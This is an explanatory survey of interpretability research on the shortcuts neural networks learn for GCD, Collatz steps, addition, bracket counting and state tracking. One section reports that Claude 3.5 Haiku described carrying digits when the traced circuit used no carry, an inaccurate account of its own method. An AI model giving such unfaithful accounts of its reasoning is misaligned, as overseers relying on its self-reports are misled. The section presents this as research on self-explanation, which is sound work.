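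In base 10, the model was right on 84.7% of random pairs but on only 13 of the first 100 divisors. In base 11, it managed 61.8% and two divisors. The best base was 420, with 96.8% and 38 divisors. Three rules describe the answers in every base:

1. All pairs with the same greatest common divisor get the same answer. This held for 99.9% of pairs.
2. The answer is correct only when the divisor is a product of primes that divide the base, up to some power of each.
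3. For any other divisor, the answer is the largest of the correctly predicted values that divides it.

The table gives the usual answer for six divisors.

| True divisor | Base 2 | Base 10 | Base 30 | Base 31 | Base 420 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| 12 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 1 | 12 |
| 15 | 1 | 5 | 15 | 1 | 15 |
| 22 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 31 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 31 | 1 |

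A procedure that looks only at the final digits would give these answers. In base 2, each zero at the end of a number stands for one factor of 2. In this base, 8 and 12 are 1000 and 1100, which end in three and two zeros. The smaller count is two, so the procedure gives 2² = 4, which is correct. For 7 and 14, written as 111 and 1110, the smaller count is zero, so it gives 2⁰ = 1, although the greatest common divisor is 7. In base 10, a number is divisible by 5 if it ends in 0 or 5, but divisibility by 3 depends on all of its digits. The final digits of 45 and 60 therefore reveal the factor of 5 in their greatest common divisor, 15, but not the factor of 3.

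The models used only the last few digits of each number. In base 210 they learned to recognise a common factor of 4 but not 8, and in base 420 a factor of 16 but not 32. In each case, the factor they recognised is the largest power of 2 that can be checked from the last two digits. In small bases they used more digits, since checking for a factor of 16 in base 10 requires the last four.

The model does so well in base 420 because 420 is 2² × 3 × 5 × 7, so 11 is the smallest divisor that cannot be detected from a number's final digits. The model gets all the divisors from 1 to 10 right, and these account for 94% of random pairs. Of the 62 divisors it gets wrong, even the most common, 11, accounts for only 0.5% of pairs. At the other extreme, the base 31 model scored 61.3%, while a program that always answered 1 would score 60.8%.

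These accuracies provide a further check on the rules. Suppose a model is right exactly when every prime factor of the divisor also divides the base. Adding up the probabilities of all such divisors gives an expected accuracy of

(6/π²) × the product of *p*²/(*p*² − 1) over the primes *p* that divide the base.

The rules predict 84.4% for base 10 (84.7% measured), 71.2% for base 15 (71.7% measured) and 97.0% for base 420 (96.8% measured). Charton's appendix combines the primes with a different formula, which gives 88.6% for base 10 and 80.3% for base 15, so the rules fit the results better than the paper's comparison suggests.

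Larger models did not find a better method. In base 30, a transformer with fewer than 300,000 weights scored 93.3% and one with 714 million scored 93.4%. In base 31, models of every size scored about 61%. Two kinds of recurrent network progressed much like the transformers, so the shortcut seems to come more from the training data and the way the task presents numbers than from the architecture.

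### Late primes and changes to the training data

The list of correct divisors grew in jumps. The base-30 model began with 17, each the product of one number from {1, 2, 4}, one from {1, 3, 9} and one from {1, 5}. Around epoch 50 (an epoch here is 300,000 examples), it learned 25 and its multiples 50, 75 and 100. It learned 8 around epoch 220 and 27 at epoch 660, each along with its multiples.

In large bases, some models eventually learned small primes that do not divide the base. A base-1000 model predicted 13 divisors correctly after 84 epochs, and its training error then stayed flat for about 100 epochs. Its accuracy on pairs whose divisor was 3 rose from 0.2% at epoch 188 to 93% at epoch 193. By epoch 220 it had also learned the multiples of 3 and predicted 22 divisors correctly. Charton compares this to grokking but notes that these models never overfitted, so the only similarity is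 the sudden jump after a long plateau.

Charton calls the method a sieve. Each time the model learns a new prime, it splits every existing group of pairs into those that share the new factor and those that do not. Euclid's algorithm needs no list of primes and works the same way for a divisor of 97 as for a divisor of 2, whereas a model using the sieve has to learn 97 separately, from examples that make up 0.006% of random pairs.

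Training on more small numbers therefore helps. The original training numbers were drawn evenly up to a million, so 90% of them exceeded 100,000. Charton switched to a log-uniform distribution, in which one-digit numbers are as common as six-digit ones, and left the tests unchanged. The number of divisors the base-10 model got right rose from 13 to 48. The highest count was 73, reached by models in three bases, including 2401. The 27 divisors these models got wrong included the 16 primes from 29 to 97, for which they answered 1.

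A second change made large divisors less rare, giving *k* a probability proportional to 1/*k* instead of 1/*k*². Combined with the first change, it raised the best count to 91. The nine divisors the model still missed were the primes from 59 to 97. Neither change replaced the sieve with Euclid's method. In base 2, the second change reduced accuracy on random pairs to 16.5%, because training no longer included enough pairs with greatest common divisor 1 for the model to learn that answer.

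A base-10 model trained with all divisors equally common was right on 81% of random pairs at epoch 266, 6% one epoch later and 4% the epoch after that, although the number of divisors it predicted correctly hardly changed. The model still put all pairs that shared no factor of 2 or 5 into one group, but its answer for the whole group changed from 1 to a mixture of 11 and 19, and then to 73. In the original training data, 1 is by far the most common divisor in that group. So when the original models answered 1, they were giving the most likely answer for numbers with those final digits, without establishing that the numbers shared no factor.

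With the same training in base 1000, a model eventually got 95 of the first 100 divisors right, but the three rules no longer described its answers. It was right on only 43% of pairs whose divisor was 1, which make up most random pairs. A count of correct divisors can therefore also overstate a model's accuracy when the model often fails on a common case.

### Loops in the Collatz sequence

Euclid's algorithm is a loop whose length varies from pair to pair. Charton and Narayanan (2025), in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, studied a function whose obvious program contains two loops of varying length. It comes from the Collatz sequence, which halves an even number and replaces an odd number *n* with (3*n* + 1)/2. From an odd start, the sequence rises for *k* steps until it reaches an even number, then falls through *k*′ halvings to the next odd number. The task is to predict that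 odd number. From 7, the sequence goes to 11, 17 and 26, and then to 13, so *k* is 3, *k*′ is 1 and the answer is 13. In general, the answer is

((3/2)^*k* × (*n* + 1) − 1) / 2^*k*′.

Once *k* and *k*′ are fixed, this is a simple formula with constant coefficients. The difficulty is that the two lengths depend on *n*.

Charton and Narayanan trained one model for each base from 2 to 57, on about 300 million random odd numbers up to a trillion. The models for bases 16, 24 and 32 reached 99.7% accuracy. Nearly all even bases reached at least 88%, while most odd bases stayed below 80%. Base 11 reached 37% and base 3 reached 25%. Accuracy rose in steps, at the same levels in every base.

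Whether a model was right depended on the input's last binary digits, even if the model received the input in another base. For any given ending, the model was either nearly always right or nearly always wrong. Each ending corresponds to one pair of loop lengths, and the models learned shorter loops first.

| Newly learned binary endings | Loop lengths (*k*, *k*′) | Inputs covered so far |
|---|---|---|
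| 001 | (1, 1) | 25% |
| 1011 | (2, 1) | 37.5% |
| 1101 and 00111 | (1, 2) and (3, 1) | 56.3% |
| 00101, 10011 and 101111 | (1, 3), (2, 2) and (4, 1) | 71.9% |

*k* is the number of ones at the end of the binary form. Less obviously, the final binary digits also determine *k*′. Charton and Narayanan suspected this from the pattern in the models' successes, then proved it. The models do better in even bases, especially powers of two, because the final digits in those bases make the binary ending easy to recognise.

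The models' errors also followed regular patterns. In odd bases, about 70% of wrong answers were exactly the right answer multiplied by two, four, eight or another small power of two, as if the model had stopped halving too early. When *k* was 1, the base-27 model handled *k*′ up to 3 and used 3 for anything longer. Starting from 21, for example, the sequence goes to 32 and then needs five halvings to reach 1, so stopping after three gives 4. When *k* was too long, the models mostly used the longest first loop they had learned, followed by a single halving. As a result, the base-24 model was always wrong on numbers ending in eleven or more binary ones. Such numbers make up about one in a thousand odd inputs, and the model made only 243 errors in 100,000.

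Charton and Narayanan conclude that the hard part is learning the control structure (the lengths of the loops), not the arithmetic. The errors support this, because a model that multiplies and divides correctly but for the wrong number of steps has evidently learned the arithmetic. But when models had to predict only *k* and *k*′, with no arithmetic, bases 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 reached 100% accuracy, while most other bases did worse than on the full task. Odd-base models stayed at 25% because they always answered (1, 1), although on the full task most of them had learned to tell several pairs of lengths apart. Charton and Narayanan suggest that the simpler task has an easy partial solution where training tends to get stuck. If so, how hard the loop lengths are to learn depends partly on what else the model has to produce.

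Long loops are also rare, so it is hard to tell whether models fail on them because they are difficult or because the models see too few examples. A given pair of lengths occurs in one of every 2^(*k*+*k*′) odd numbers. Making all values of *k* up to 16 equally common in training reduced accuracy to almost zero in odd bases and lowered it in most even bases, so rarity is not the whole explanation. In base 24, however, accuracy rose from 99.7% to 100% after rounding, which suggests that rarity caused most of the errors there. It is unknown how the odd-base models recognise binary endings. Separate models that Charton and Narayanan trained to convert numbers between bases mostly scored below 0.2%.

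The paper also says that the models "do not rely on shortcuts", meaning that they learn real mathematical properties of the sequence. They do learn such properties, but a procedure based on sound mathematics can still be a shortcut. The base-24 model's procedure is one, because it matches the intended function on nearly all training inputs but fails predictably once a loop gets too long. The base-3 model is right on a quarter of its inputs, so its procedure is better described as a partial solution.

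### Addition in language models

The models described so far each learned a single task, whereas a language model picks up arithmetic while learning to predict the next token of ordinary text. Nobody specifies how it should add, so the natural standard is the method taught in schools: add the units, carry the one if necessary, then add the tens.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four openly available models do arithmetic: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, and two sizes of Llama 3. They used short problems such as 226 − 68, in which every number was a single token. By swapping internal activity between problems, they found that a few attention heads bring the two numbers and the operation together at the final position. Middle and later feed-forward layers then produce the answer. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of these layers were enough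 to preserve most of the model's performance.

Many of these neurons respond to simple patterns. One activates on subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and others activate when, for example, the first number is even. Each neuron slightly raises the logits of certain answers or supplies information to later layers, and the correct answer, 158, ends up with the highest logit. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one pattern, but the test was fairly loose, requiring only a 60% overlap between the problems that activated a neuron and those that fitted the pattern.

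The ablations are stronger evidence. Removing the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy on problems that fitted it by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and lowered accuracy on other problems less. In Pythia, removing 25 neurons per layer whose patterns fitted the problem brought accuracy close to zero, while removing the same number of important neurons at random lowered it much less. The evidence about mistakes is weaker. In a sample of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the wrong ones had more matching neurons on average, but those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less total support.

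Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found more order in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, which added two numbers from 0 to 99 with accuracies of 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0%. These models represent a number by its position along a line and on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The numbers 36 and 86 coincide on the first three circles, because they have the same last digit, but are on opposite sides of the fourth. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this arrangement a helix. In GPT-J, attention heads carry the helices of the two numbers to the final position, feed-forward layers 14 to 18 build the helix of the sum, and later layers convert it into logits.

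To test whether GPT-J uses this arrangement, they replaced its internal state for the first number with the nearest point on the helix. At the best layer, this raised the correct answer's logit by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the original state and 6.13 for a generic summary with the same number of dimensions. They suggest that GPT-J uses circles because small errors of position matter less on a circle that repeats every ten numbers, where neighbouring numbers are further apart than on a line. A straight line fitted GPT-J's representation of the numbers almost perfectly, but adding along that line gave the right answer for fewer than 20% of sums below 100, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J itself.

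"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" identifies the method as the clock, the rotation that small transformers use for modular addition, but its experiments could not isolate the step that combines the two helices into one. In small networks, that step distinguishes the clock from the pizza method. The paper therefore has weaker evidence for the clock in particular than for the use of circles, which is well supported.

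GPT-J's mistakes rule out one form of the school method of adding digit by digit and carrying. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. Forgetting to carry makes an answer 10 too low, but only when the units add up to 10 or more, and GPT-J's answers that were 10 too low were not significantly more common on such sums. Kantamneni and Tegmark trace the errors to the last stage, where the logits rise and fall with a period of 10, so the wrong answers with the highest logits are 10 above and 10 below the right one.

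### Heuristics, circles and parallel paths

The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. They cover two of the same models and close relatives of a third, and both locate the calculation in a small share of the neurons in middle and late feed-forward layers. The response of a neuron that detects even numbers repeats every two numbers, and the response of one that detects numbers ending in 6 repeats every ten, so some of the heuristics are also positions on the circles. In the small networks that add modulo 113, each neuron likewise follows one frequency and gives a little support to many candidate answers. Such a network would also look like a collection of heuristics to someone examining one neuron at a time, because the rotation would be visible only in the neurons' combined contributions.

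Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use wave-like features but regard them as only part of the mechanism. The size of that part seems to depend on the model and the task. Formulas based on the helix preserved about 75% of the performance of GPT-J's important neurons. In Llama3.1-8B, the helix of the sum explained less, and Kantamneni and Tegmark think this model probably uses a modified method. Each group drew its main evidence from the model that better fits its account, Llama3-8B for the heuristics and GPT-J for the helix. The helix also did worse than the generic summary on whole-number division, multiplication by 1.5 and solving a simple equation, so it does not explain all arithmetic in these models.

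*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), by the AI company Anthropic, describes two parallel paths that its model Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add 36 and 59. One estimates the sum at around 92, and the other determines from 6 plus 9 that the last digit is 5. Together they give 95. This fits the helix well, because a circle that repeats every ten numbers carries the last digit, while the line and the largest circle carry the approximate size. It may also explain why GPT-J's errors are so often exactly 10, since an accurate last digit with a slightly wrong estimate would give 85 or 105. These connections are only inferences across different models, and Anthropic notes that its tracing method captures only a fraction of the computation even for short inputs.

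Later studies suggest that models use the same components in other tasks. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that a Llama model uses ordinary base-10 addition for concepts that repeat in a cycle, such as months. The researchers used only addition problems to locate the circles for periods 2, 5 and 10. Changing the model's position on those circles then steered its answers to the cyclic questions. This algorithm is unintended because the obvious choice for months would be the clock, with a circle of period 12 that handles the wrap-around automatically.

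*Convergent Evolution* (2026) finds wave-like number representations throughout the language models it examined, but warns against inferring a shared method from them. In models trained on addition from scratch, how the input split numbers into tokens determined whether the waves appeared. When each number was a single token, several strategies worked, and which representation emerged depended haphazardly on the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights. All the readings of language models above concern numbers that fit into one token, and Nikankin and colleagues caution that models that process digits separately might work differently. Some evidence suggests that they do on longer sums. *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, cites an account by Wen and colleagues in which mistakes in ten-digit additions tend to be off by one because noise pushes an internal carry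 signal across a digit boundary. Such errors require something like a carry, and GPT-J's mistakes on two-digit sums gave no evidence of one.

### A model's description of its own method

When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude described the school method, including carrying the one. Part of that description is roughly right, since one of the traced paths does combine the 6 and the 9. But the traced circuit has no carry, and the tens come from the estimate. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to develop its own method of mental arithmetic without such a guide. Training rewards an explanation for resembling human text but doesn't require it to match the internal calculation.

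This evidence comes from one sum in one model, and the tracing method is partial, so it could have missed a carry. But the explanation of why the mismatch arises would apply to any skill that people describe in one way and a network carries out in another. It also means that asking a model how it reached an answer is a poor substitute for examining its internals, even when the answer is right and the method it describes is valid.

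Claude gave its account of 36 + 59 after answering, so the account could not have contributed to the answer. When a model instead writes out the steps before it answers, each written carry becomes part of the input for the next column. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) uses four-digit sums worked column by column, where researchers can change the incoming carry and hold the rest of the arithmetic fixed. For a column such as 6 + 8 + 1, it also compares the probability of the correct 15 with that of 14, the subtotal without the carry. Experiments like these can show whether the written carry affects the next result.

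## Shortcuts in counting brackets and tracking state

In Python, a flat list ends with one closing bracket, and a list inside another list ends with two. A programmer would choose between them by counting up at each opening bracket and down at each closing one. A small transformer trained by Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead uses the share of opening brackets in the text so far. This usually works, but it fails on long lists and on lists that come after a stray bracket.

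### The bracket circuit

Gao and colleagues keep most weights at zero by zeroing all but the largest in each matrix after every training update. The number they keep starts high and falls during the first half of training. To find the circuit for a task, they attach an on-off switch to each node, which is a single neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a component reads from or writes to the residual stream. An optimiser then adjusts the switches to keep the error on the task low with as few nodes on as possible. Nodes that are switched off stay fixed at their average activity over the training data, so they carry no information about the particular input.

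The circuit that chooses between one closing bracket and two has three steps.

1. **Detect.** The embedding of an opening bracket activates three channels of the residual stream. An attention head in an early layer adds these up into one value, which is high at opening brackets.
2. **Average.** The head's queries are close to zero, so every token gets about the same weight. The head therefore returns the average of the detector over the whole context, and later layers use this average as a measure of depth.
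3. **Threshold.** A second head uses the average as its query. A fixed competing score, the attention sink, absorbs nearly all of this head's attention unless the query is large. When it is large enough, the head raises the logit of the double bracket.

The weakness comes from the second step. A head that weights all tokens equally measures a proportion, which depends on the length of the text. Suppose the detector is 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the threshold is 0.15. (These numbers are invented.)

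| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Circuit's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | two | two |
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | one | one |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | one | two |
| Flat list after a comment with a bracket | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | two | one |

Gao and colleagues used the circuit to predict the failures in the last two rows, then confirmed them. When they put a comment containing an opening bracket before a flat list, the model closed the list with two brackets. When they lengthened a nested list, the averaged signal shrank and the model switched to a single bracket. The model's probability of answering correctly closely followed the size of the signal.

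The long lists caused errors in the complete network as well as the pruned circuit. The errors in the complete network matter because a replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, presents evidence that circuits pruned this way can misrepresent the full model. Long lists also caused errors in ordinary dense transformers of similar ability, so sparse training did not create the weakness. The dense models may average their brackets too, but their errors are only indirect evidence of that.

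### One update per input

Keeping count of open brackets is a simple kind of **state tracking**, which means following something that changes with each new input. The standard model of it is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states and a rule for moving between them. If *q* is the state and *σ* the input, the rule δ gives each new state from the previous one:

*q*ₜ = δ(*q*ₜ₋₁, *σ*ₜ).

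A light switch is an automaton with two states. Five cups that someone keeps swapping form an automaton with 120 states, one for each order of the cups. The obvious way to track the state is to update it after each input, using the result of the previous update. A recurrent network works this way by design. A transformer processes all positions at once, and the number of steps it can carry out in sequence depends on its number of layers, which is usually far smaller than the number of inputs.

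*The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) illustrates a way round this with parity, which is whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. The first layer finds the parity of each pair of neighbouring bits, the second combines pairs into fours, and so on, so eight bits take three layers instead of eight successive updates. For 10110100, the pairs give 1, 0, 1 and 0, the fours give 1 and 1, and the whole string gives 0, meaning even.

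Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) proved in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that a version of this works for every finite automaton. Each input corresponds to a table that lists the next state for every possible starting state. The tables for two consecutive inputs can be combined into one that covers both, even if the actual state is unknown. Tables can therefore be combined in pairs, just as bits can, and seven rounds are enough for 128 inputs.

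Some automata have even shallower solutions. For parity, an attention head that weights all positions equally can supply the number of ones so far, and a feed-forward layer can convert that number into odd or even. Another automaton tracks a piece that moves left or right along a row of squares with a wall at each end. A move into a wall has no effect, so adding up all the moves can give the wrong position. But if the network can find the last time the piece was at a wall, it only has to add up the moves since then.

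| Automaton | Layers needed for *T* inputs | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Any | Proportional to log *T* | Combine neighbouring tables in pairs |
| Any solvable automaton | Independent of *T* | Break it down into counters and memory cells |
| Piece between two walls | 2, with an extra pooling operation | Find the last contact with a wall |

An automaton is solvable if it breaks down into counters that wrap around and memory cells that inputs can overwrite. The group S₅, the permutations of five objects, does not break down in this way. Liu and colleagues showed that no transformer of fixed depth and reasonable width can track these permutations at every length unless the circuit classes TC⁰ and NC¹ are the same, which researchers think is unlikely. The general construction for solvable automata keeps the depth fixed, but its width grows exponentially or faster with the number of states.

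Liu and colleagues call all these solutions shortcuts, because their depth grows more slowly than the length of the input. By their definition, a shortcut must give the right answer on every input, so it is an alien algorithm in the sense defined earlier. "Shallow solution" is a less confusing name.

### What training finds

The proofs show that shallow solutions exist, but training might not find them. Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using random sequences of 100 inputs. For every automaton, including S₅, the best of 20 runs reached over 99% accuracy on new sequences, though training was unstable. Memorisation cannot explain this accuracy, since the networks saw at most a million of the 2¹⁰⁰ or more possible sequences.

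Liu and colleagues did not work out in general which solutions the networks had found. In the task with two walls, though, some attention heads concentrated on the moments when the piece was at a wall, as the two-layer construction requires. In the parity task, each bit in the training sequences was equally likely to be 0 or 1, and accuracy fell as the test sequences moved away from that balance. Accuracy depended on how many ones a sequence contained, which fits a network that counts the ones and has memorised which totals are odd. Only about one in a thousand random 100-bit sequences contains more than 65 ones, so the network has few chances to learn those totals.

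Such a network has learned a shortcut in the usual sense, because it handles only the totals that were common in training. The step-by-step method doesn't require memorising totals, and an LSTM, which is a recurrent network, stayed fully accurate on the unbalanced sequences.

Accuracy also fell sharply on sequences longer than those in training. Randomly shifting the position labels during training, which exposed the network to later positions, improved accuracy but did not make it perfect. Liu and colleagues got better results by having the transformer write out each state before computing the next, with attention biased towards recent tokens. It then learned the step-by-step procedure and remained accurate on longer sequences.

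### Two ways to follow a permutation

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) found two mechanisms in transformers trained on permutations of three and five objects. Most of their experiments started from Pythia-160M, a small language model already trained on text. They trained it further to give the order of the objects after each permutation in a sequence of 100.

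The **associative** mechanism combines neighbouring permutations in pairs, then fours, then eights. The **parity-associative** mechanism first works out whether the whole sequence amounts to an odd or even number of swaps. It can do this in a few layers because parity depends only on how many of the permutations are odd, not on their order. Parity rules out half of the possible answers, and the network finds the correct one among those left by combining permutations in stages.

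Li and colleagues used several tests to tell the mechanisms apart. In one, they changed the first permutation in a sequence, which changes the final answer. They then took one layer's internal values for the beginning of the original sequence, copied them into the run on the changed sequence, and checked whether the original answer came back. In both mechanisms, the stretch they had to copy grew roughly exponentially with depth, as expected if each layer merges groups twice as long as the last. In the parity-associative networks, copying the values for part of the sequence often restored only part of the answer, because the deeper layers already held the parity of the changed sequence and the network therefore chose from the wrong half of the possible orders.

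They also trained simple classifiers, or probes, to read the parity from the internal values. The probes worked from early layers onwards in parity-associative networks, where some attention heads attended mainly to odd permutations. In associative networks, the probes could read parity only at the last layer or not at all, and no such heads appeared. During training, parity-associative networks first learned parity for the whole length of the sequence and only later the exact order, whereas associative networks improved on both together.

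These tests agreed and rule out a network that makes one update per layer, but they do not fully specify the algorithm. Li and colleagues describe the results as necessary but not sufficient evidence for each mechanism, and they leave open how parity-associative networks combine the information that parity does not supply. For three objects, a fixed number of layers would be enough for sequences of any length, but the researchers found no sign of that solution either.

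The mechanism a network learned depended mainly on its architecture and starting weights, and its size had almost no effect. Pythia models tended to learn the associative mechanism if they had been pretrained on text and the parity-associative one if they had not. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two, whether or not they had been pretrained. Sometimes two runs learned different mechanisms when only the order of their training data differed.

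Li and colleagues could also influence which mechanism a network learned. Networks first trained to predict parity went on to learn the parity-associative mechanism, even pretrained Pythia models that would otherwise have learned the associative one. Networks first trained on artificial documents in which some permutations tended to occur together always learned the associative mechanism. Documents of uniformly random permutations had no effect, so the structure of the documents must have mattered. It is less clear why that structure discourages networks from using parity. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) still lists as an open question when training favours algebraic shortcuts over step-by-step or pairwise methods.

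Associative and parity-associative networks were both accurate up to about the length of their training sequences, then got worse abruptly. Li and colleagues recorded the length at which accuracy fell below 98%. In associative networks, this length was the same for parity and for the exact order. In parity-associative networks, it was longer for parity, so at some lengths these networks got the parity right but often got the order wrong. Associative networks usually generalized better to longer sequences.

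A lack of layers cannot fully explain this drop, because Pythia-160M has 12, and 12 rounds of pairing could in principle combine 4,096 permutations. Pairwise combination is correct at any length, but the networks learned a version that works reliably only at the lengths they were trained on.

### Half-learned states

A parity-associative network goes through a stage in which it gets parity right but not the exact order. Some transformers never get past a similar stage. In *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, Zhang and Li (2026) trained small transformers from scratch on sequences of 100 elements from various groups. On the even permutations of four objects, which have 12 possible states, one four-layer network reached only 24.98% accuracy from position 17 onwards. These states fall into three classes of four. The network picked the right class 99.96% of the time, but gave the four states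 within it nearly equal probability.

A network that ignores the order of its inputs can still determine which of these classes the result belongs to. Take three objects, ABC. Swapping the first two and then the last two gives BCA, while the same swaps in the opposite order give CAB. Both are even permutations, and the only other even permutation is ABC. A network that uses only which swaps occurred can therefore narrow the answer down to these three possibilities.

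Zhang and Li proved that, for random inputs, the best possible accuracy for a model that ignores input order approaches one divided by the class size as the sequence gets longer. This prediction has no adjustable parameters. For three objects, each class has three states, and networks that got the class right gave the right state 33.3% of the time. For all permutations of four objects, each class has 12 states, and networks that got the class right gave the right state 8.3% of the time. Shuffling the earlier inputs hardly changed the networks' predictions beyond the first few positions, as expected if order has little influence.

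More training did not solve the problem. After five million updates on permutations of four objects, one network could track the exact state for only nine steps. At later positions, it got the parity right 99.67% of the time but the exact state right in about one case in twelve. Like the base-3 Collatz model, this network has only a partial solution.

This result is worse than the ones Liu and Li and their colleagues obtained, probably in part because of depth. Four rounds of pairing cover only 16 inputs, whereas the earlier studies included much deeper networks. Zhang and Li also looked for a reason in training, and found that the signals that would separate the members of a class largely cancel out when averaged over examples. But their attempts to alter those signals did not extend exact tracking, so they leave the cause open.

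Recurrent networks also went through partial stages, but of a different kind, and most went on to track the exact state. On the even permutations of five objects, all 60 states belong to a single order-blind class, so these classes don't help, and the transformers stayed at chance. All six recurrent networks that Zhang and Li examined went through a stage of tracking where only two of the five objects were. Knowing those two positions leaves three possible even permutations, and accuracy settled near one third before rising.

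Zhang and Li tested this interpretation by copying a few components of the internal state from one sequence into another. Over the next 50 inputs, between 90.0% and 99.9% of the predictions were consistent with the two objects having started from their positions in the first sequence. So the networks were already updating a state step by step, though at first only part of it.

### A separate solution for each length

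A model that has learned a step-by-step method on short sequences should need little further training for longer ones. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, measured this by dividing the total training data that separate models, one per length, needed by the amount a single model needed to learn all the lengths together. The result, called the sharing factor, is well above 1 if training on one length helps with others.

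For addition modulo 5 with sequences of 2 to 10 numbers, recurrent networks had factors far above 1 in the formats that suited them. Transformers had factors of about 1 or less in every format. When they wrote out the running totals after reading the whole input, their factor was 0.28, so training on all the lengths together took more than three times as much data as training a separate model for each length. The combinations of network and format with high factors were also the ones that worked on sequences longer than those in training.

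With sequences of up to 20 numbers and a running total required at each position, an LSTM needed 80 training sequences and a transformer needed about two million. When the totals were written afterwards instead, the transformer needed 1,700. Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that transformers learn a largely separate solution for each length. The sharing factor makes this plausible, but it measures only how much data training requires, not whether the circuits are separate.

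*What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026) reports that adding recurrence to a transformer extends the lengths at which it can track states, provided that the inputs and positions have a suitable form. Making an ordinary transformer larger did not bring comparable gains. Even with recurrence, accuracy approached chance on much longer sequences. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) proves that the problems on which transformers are thought to generalise to longer inputs exclude some in its second-easiest category, which corresponds to following variables that a program can overwrite.

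### Objects in boxes

State tracking comes up for language models in ordinary text, where the things that change have names. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave models short descriptions of seven boxes and their contents, followed by instructions to put in, remove or move objects. The models had to complete a sentence about what one box contained. The researchers mainly studied CodeLlama-13B and repeated many of the tests on the larger Llama-3.1-70B.

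The researchers trained probes on CodeLlama's internal values at the last word before the answer. The probes predicted with nearly 90% accuracy whether an object mentioned in the text was in the box being asked about, but their accuracy stayed below 30% when predicting where each mentioned object was. The researchers also found no sign that the model worked through the changes to the relevant box one layer at a time. It appears to collect the relevant objects from the text in parallel once it reaches the question. Tang and colleagues suggest that this differs from the permutation results because the text names each object, so the model can look objects up without updating a state.

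Removal is harder to handle by lookup, because the object's name is still in the text. CodeLlama marks the object in the removal instruction with a signal that later makes the model less likely to name it. The signal applies to the object in every box. In the original test set, each object exists only once, so removing it everywhere always gives the right answer. Tang and colleagues designed three situations where this fails, with 300 examples of each, and counted how often the model wrongly left the object out.

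| Situation | Example | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The object is in another box | The hat is in Box 3; remove the hat from Box 0 | 84% | 49% |
| Two boxes hold the same kind of object | Boxes 0 and 3 each hold a pill; remove the pill from Box 0 | 56% | 27% |
| The object comes back | Remove the peach from Box 1; put the peach in Box 0 | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the signal at a single layer made CodeLlama name the missing object in 66% of the failures of the first kind and 73% of the second, which is good evidence that the signal caused them. Erasing it corrected only 24% of the failures of the third kind, where the model also has to account for the order of the instructions. Llama-3.1-70B almost never failed in this third way, so it cannot rely only on a removal signal that ignores order.

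CodeLlama also encoded the information needed for a better method. A probe could decode which object had left which box from the model's activations at the box number in each removal instruction. Erasing this information did not change the model's answers about removed objects, although erasing the corresponding information for instructions to put an object in a box did change its answers.

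## Transformers converted into readable programs

Most of the readings described so far worked backwards from a finished network, so they could be incomplete in ways that are hard to notice. Converting a transformer into code removes some of the guesswork. Friedman and colleagues restrict the transformer before training so that it translates exactly into Python. Huang and colleagues train an ordinary transformer and translate it afterwards, with some approximation.

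Both methods build on RASP, the programming language modelled on transformers, which Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced in 2021. Its *select* operation compares a query at each position with the keys at all positions and records which pairs match. *Aggregate* then combines the values at the matching positions, and a third kind of operation works on each position separately, as a feed-forward layer does. A RASP program can reverse a four-letter word in a few lines. If the letters are at positions 1 to 4 and an end marker is at position 5, the program subtracts each position's number from 5 to find which letter to copy there, so position 1 gets the letter from position 4. An existing compiler, Tracr, turns such programs into transformer weights. Friedman and colleagues wanted to go the other way, from trained weights to a program.

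### Named variables and fixed rules

A Transformer Program stores each component's output as a separate named variable instead of adding it to a vector that all components share. It starts with two variables, the token and the position, and each attention head or feed-forward layer adds one more.

An attention head uses one variable as its query, one as its key and one as its value. A table pairs each query value with exactly one key value. If several positions match, the head copies the value from the nearest one, and if none match, it copies from the start of the sequence. Some heads count the matches instead of copying. Feed-forward layers are lookup tables that read two variables, so a table for two variables with eight possible values each has 64 entries. A final classifier scores each possible answer by adding up weights for all the variables, then picks the answer with the highest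 score.

Each choice starts out as a blend of options, because training changes a model gradually and can't do that with an all-or-nothing choice between two variables. A setting called the temperature controls how mixed the blend is. Friedman and colleagues lower it from 3.0 to 0.01 over 250 passes through the data, then keep the most probable option for each choice.

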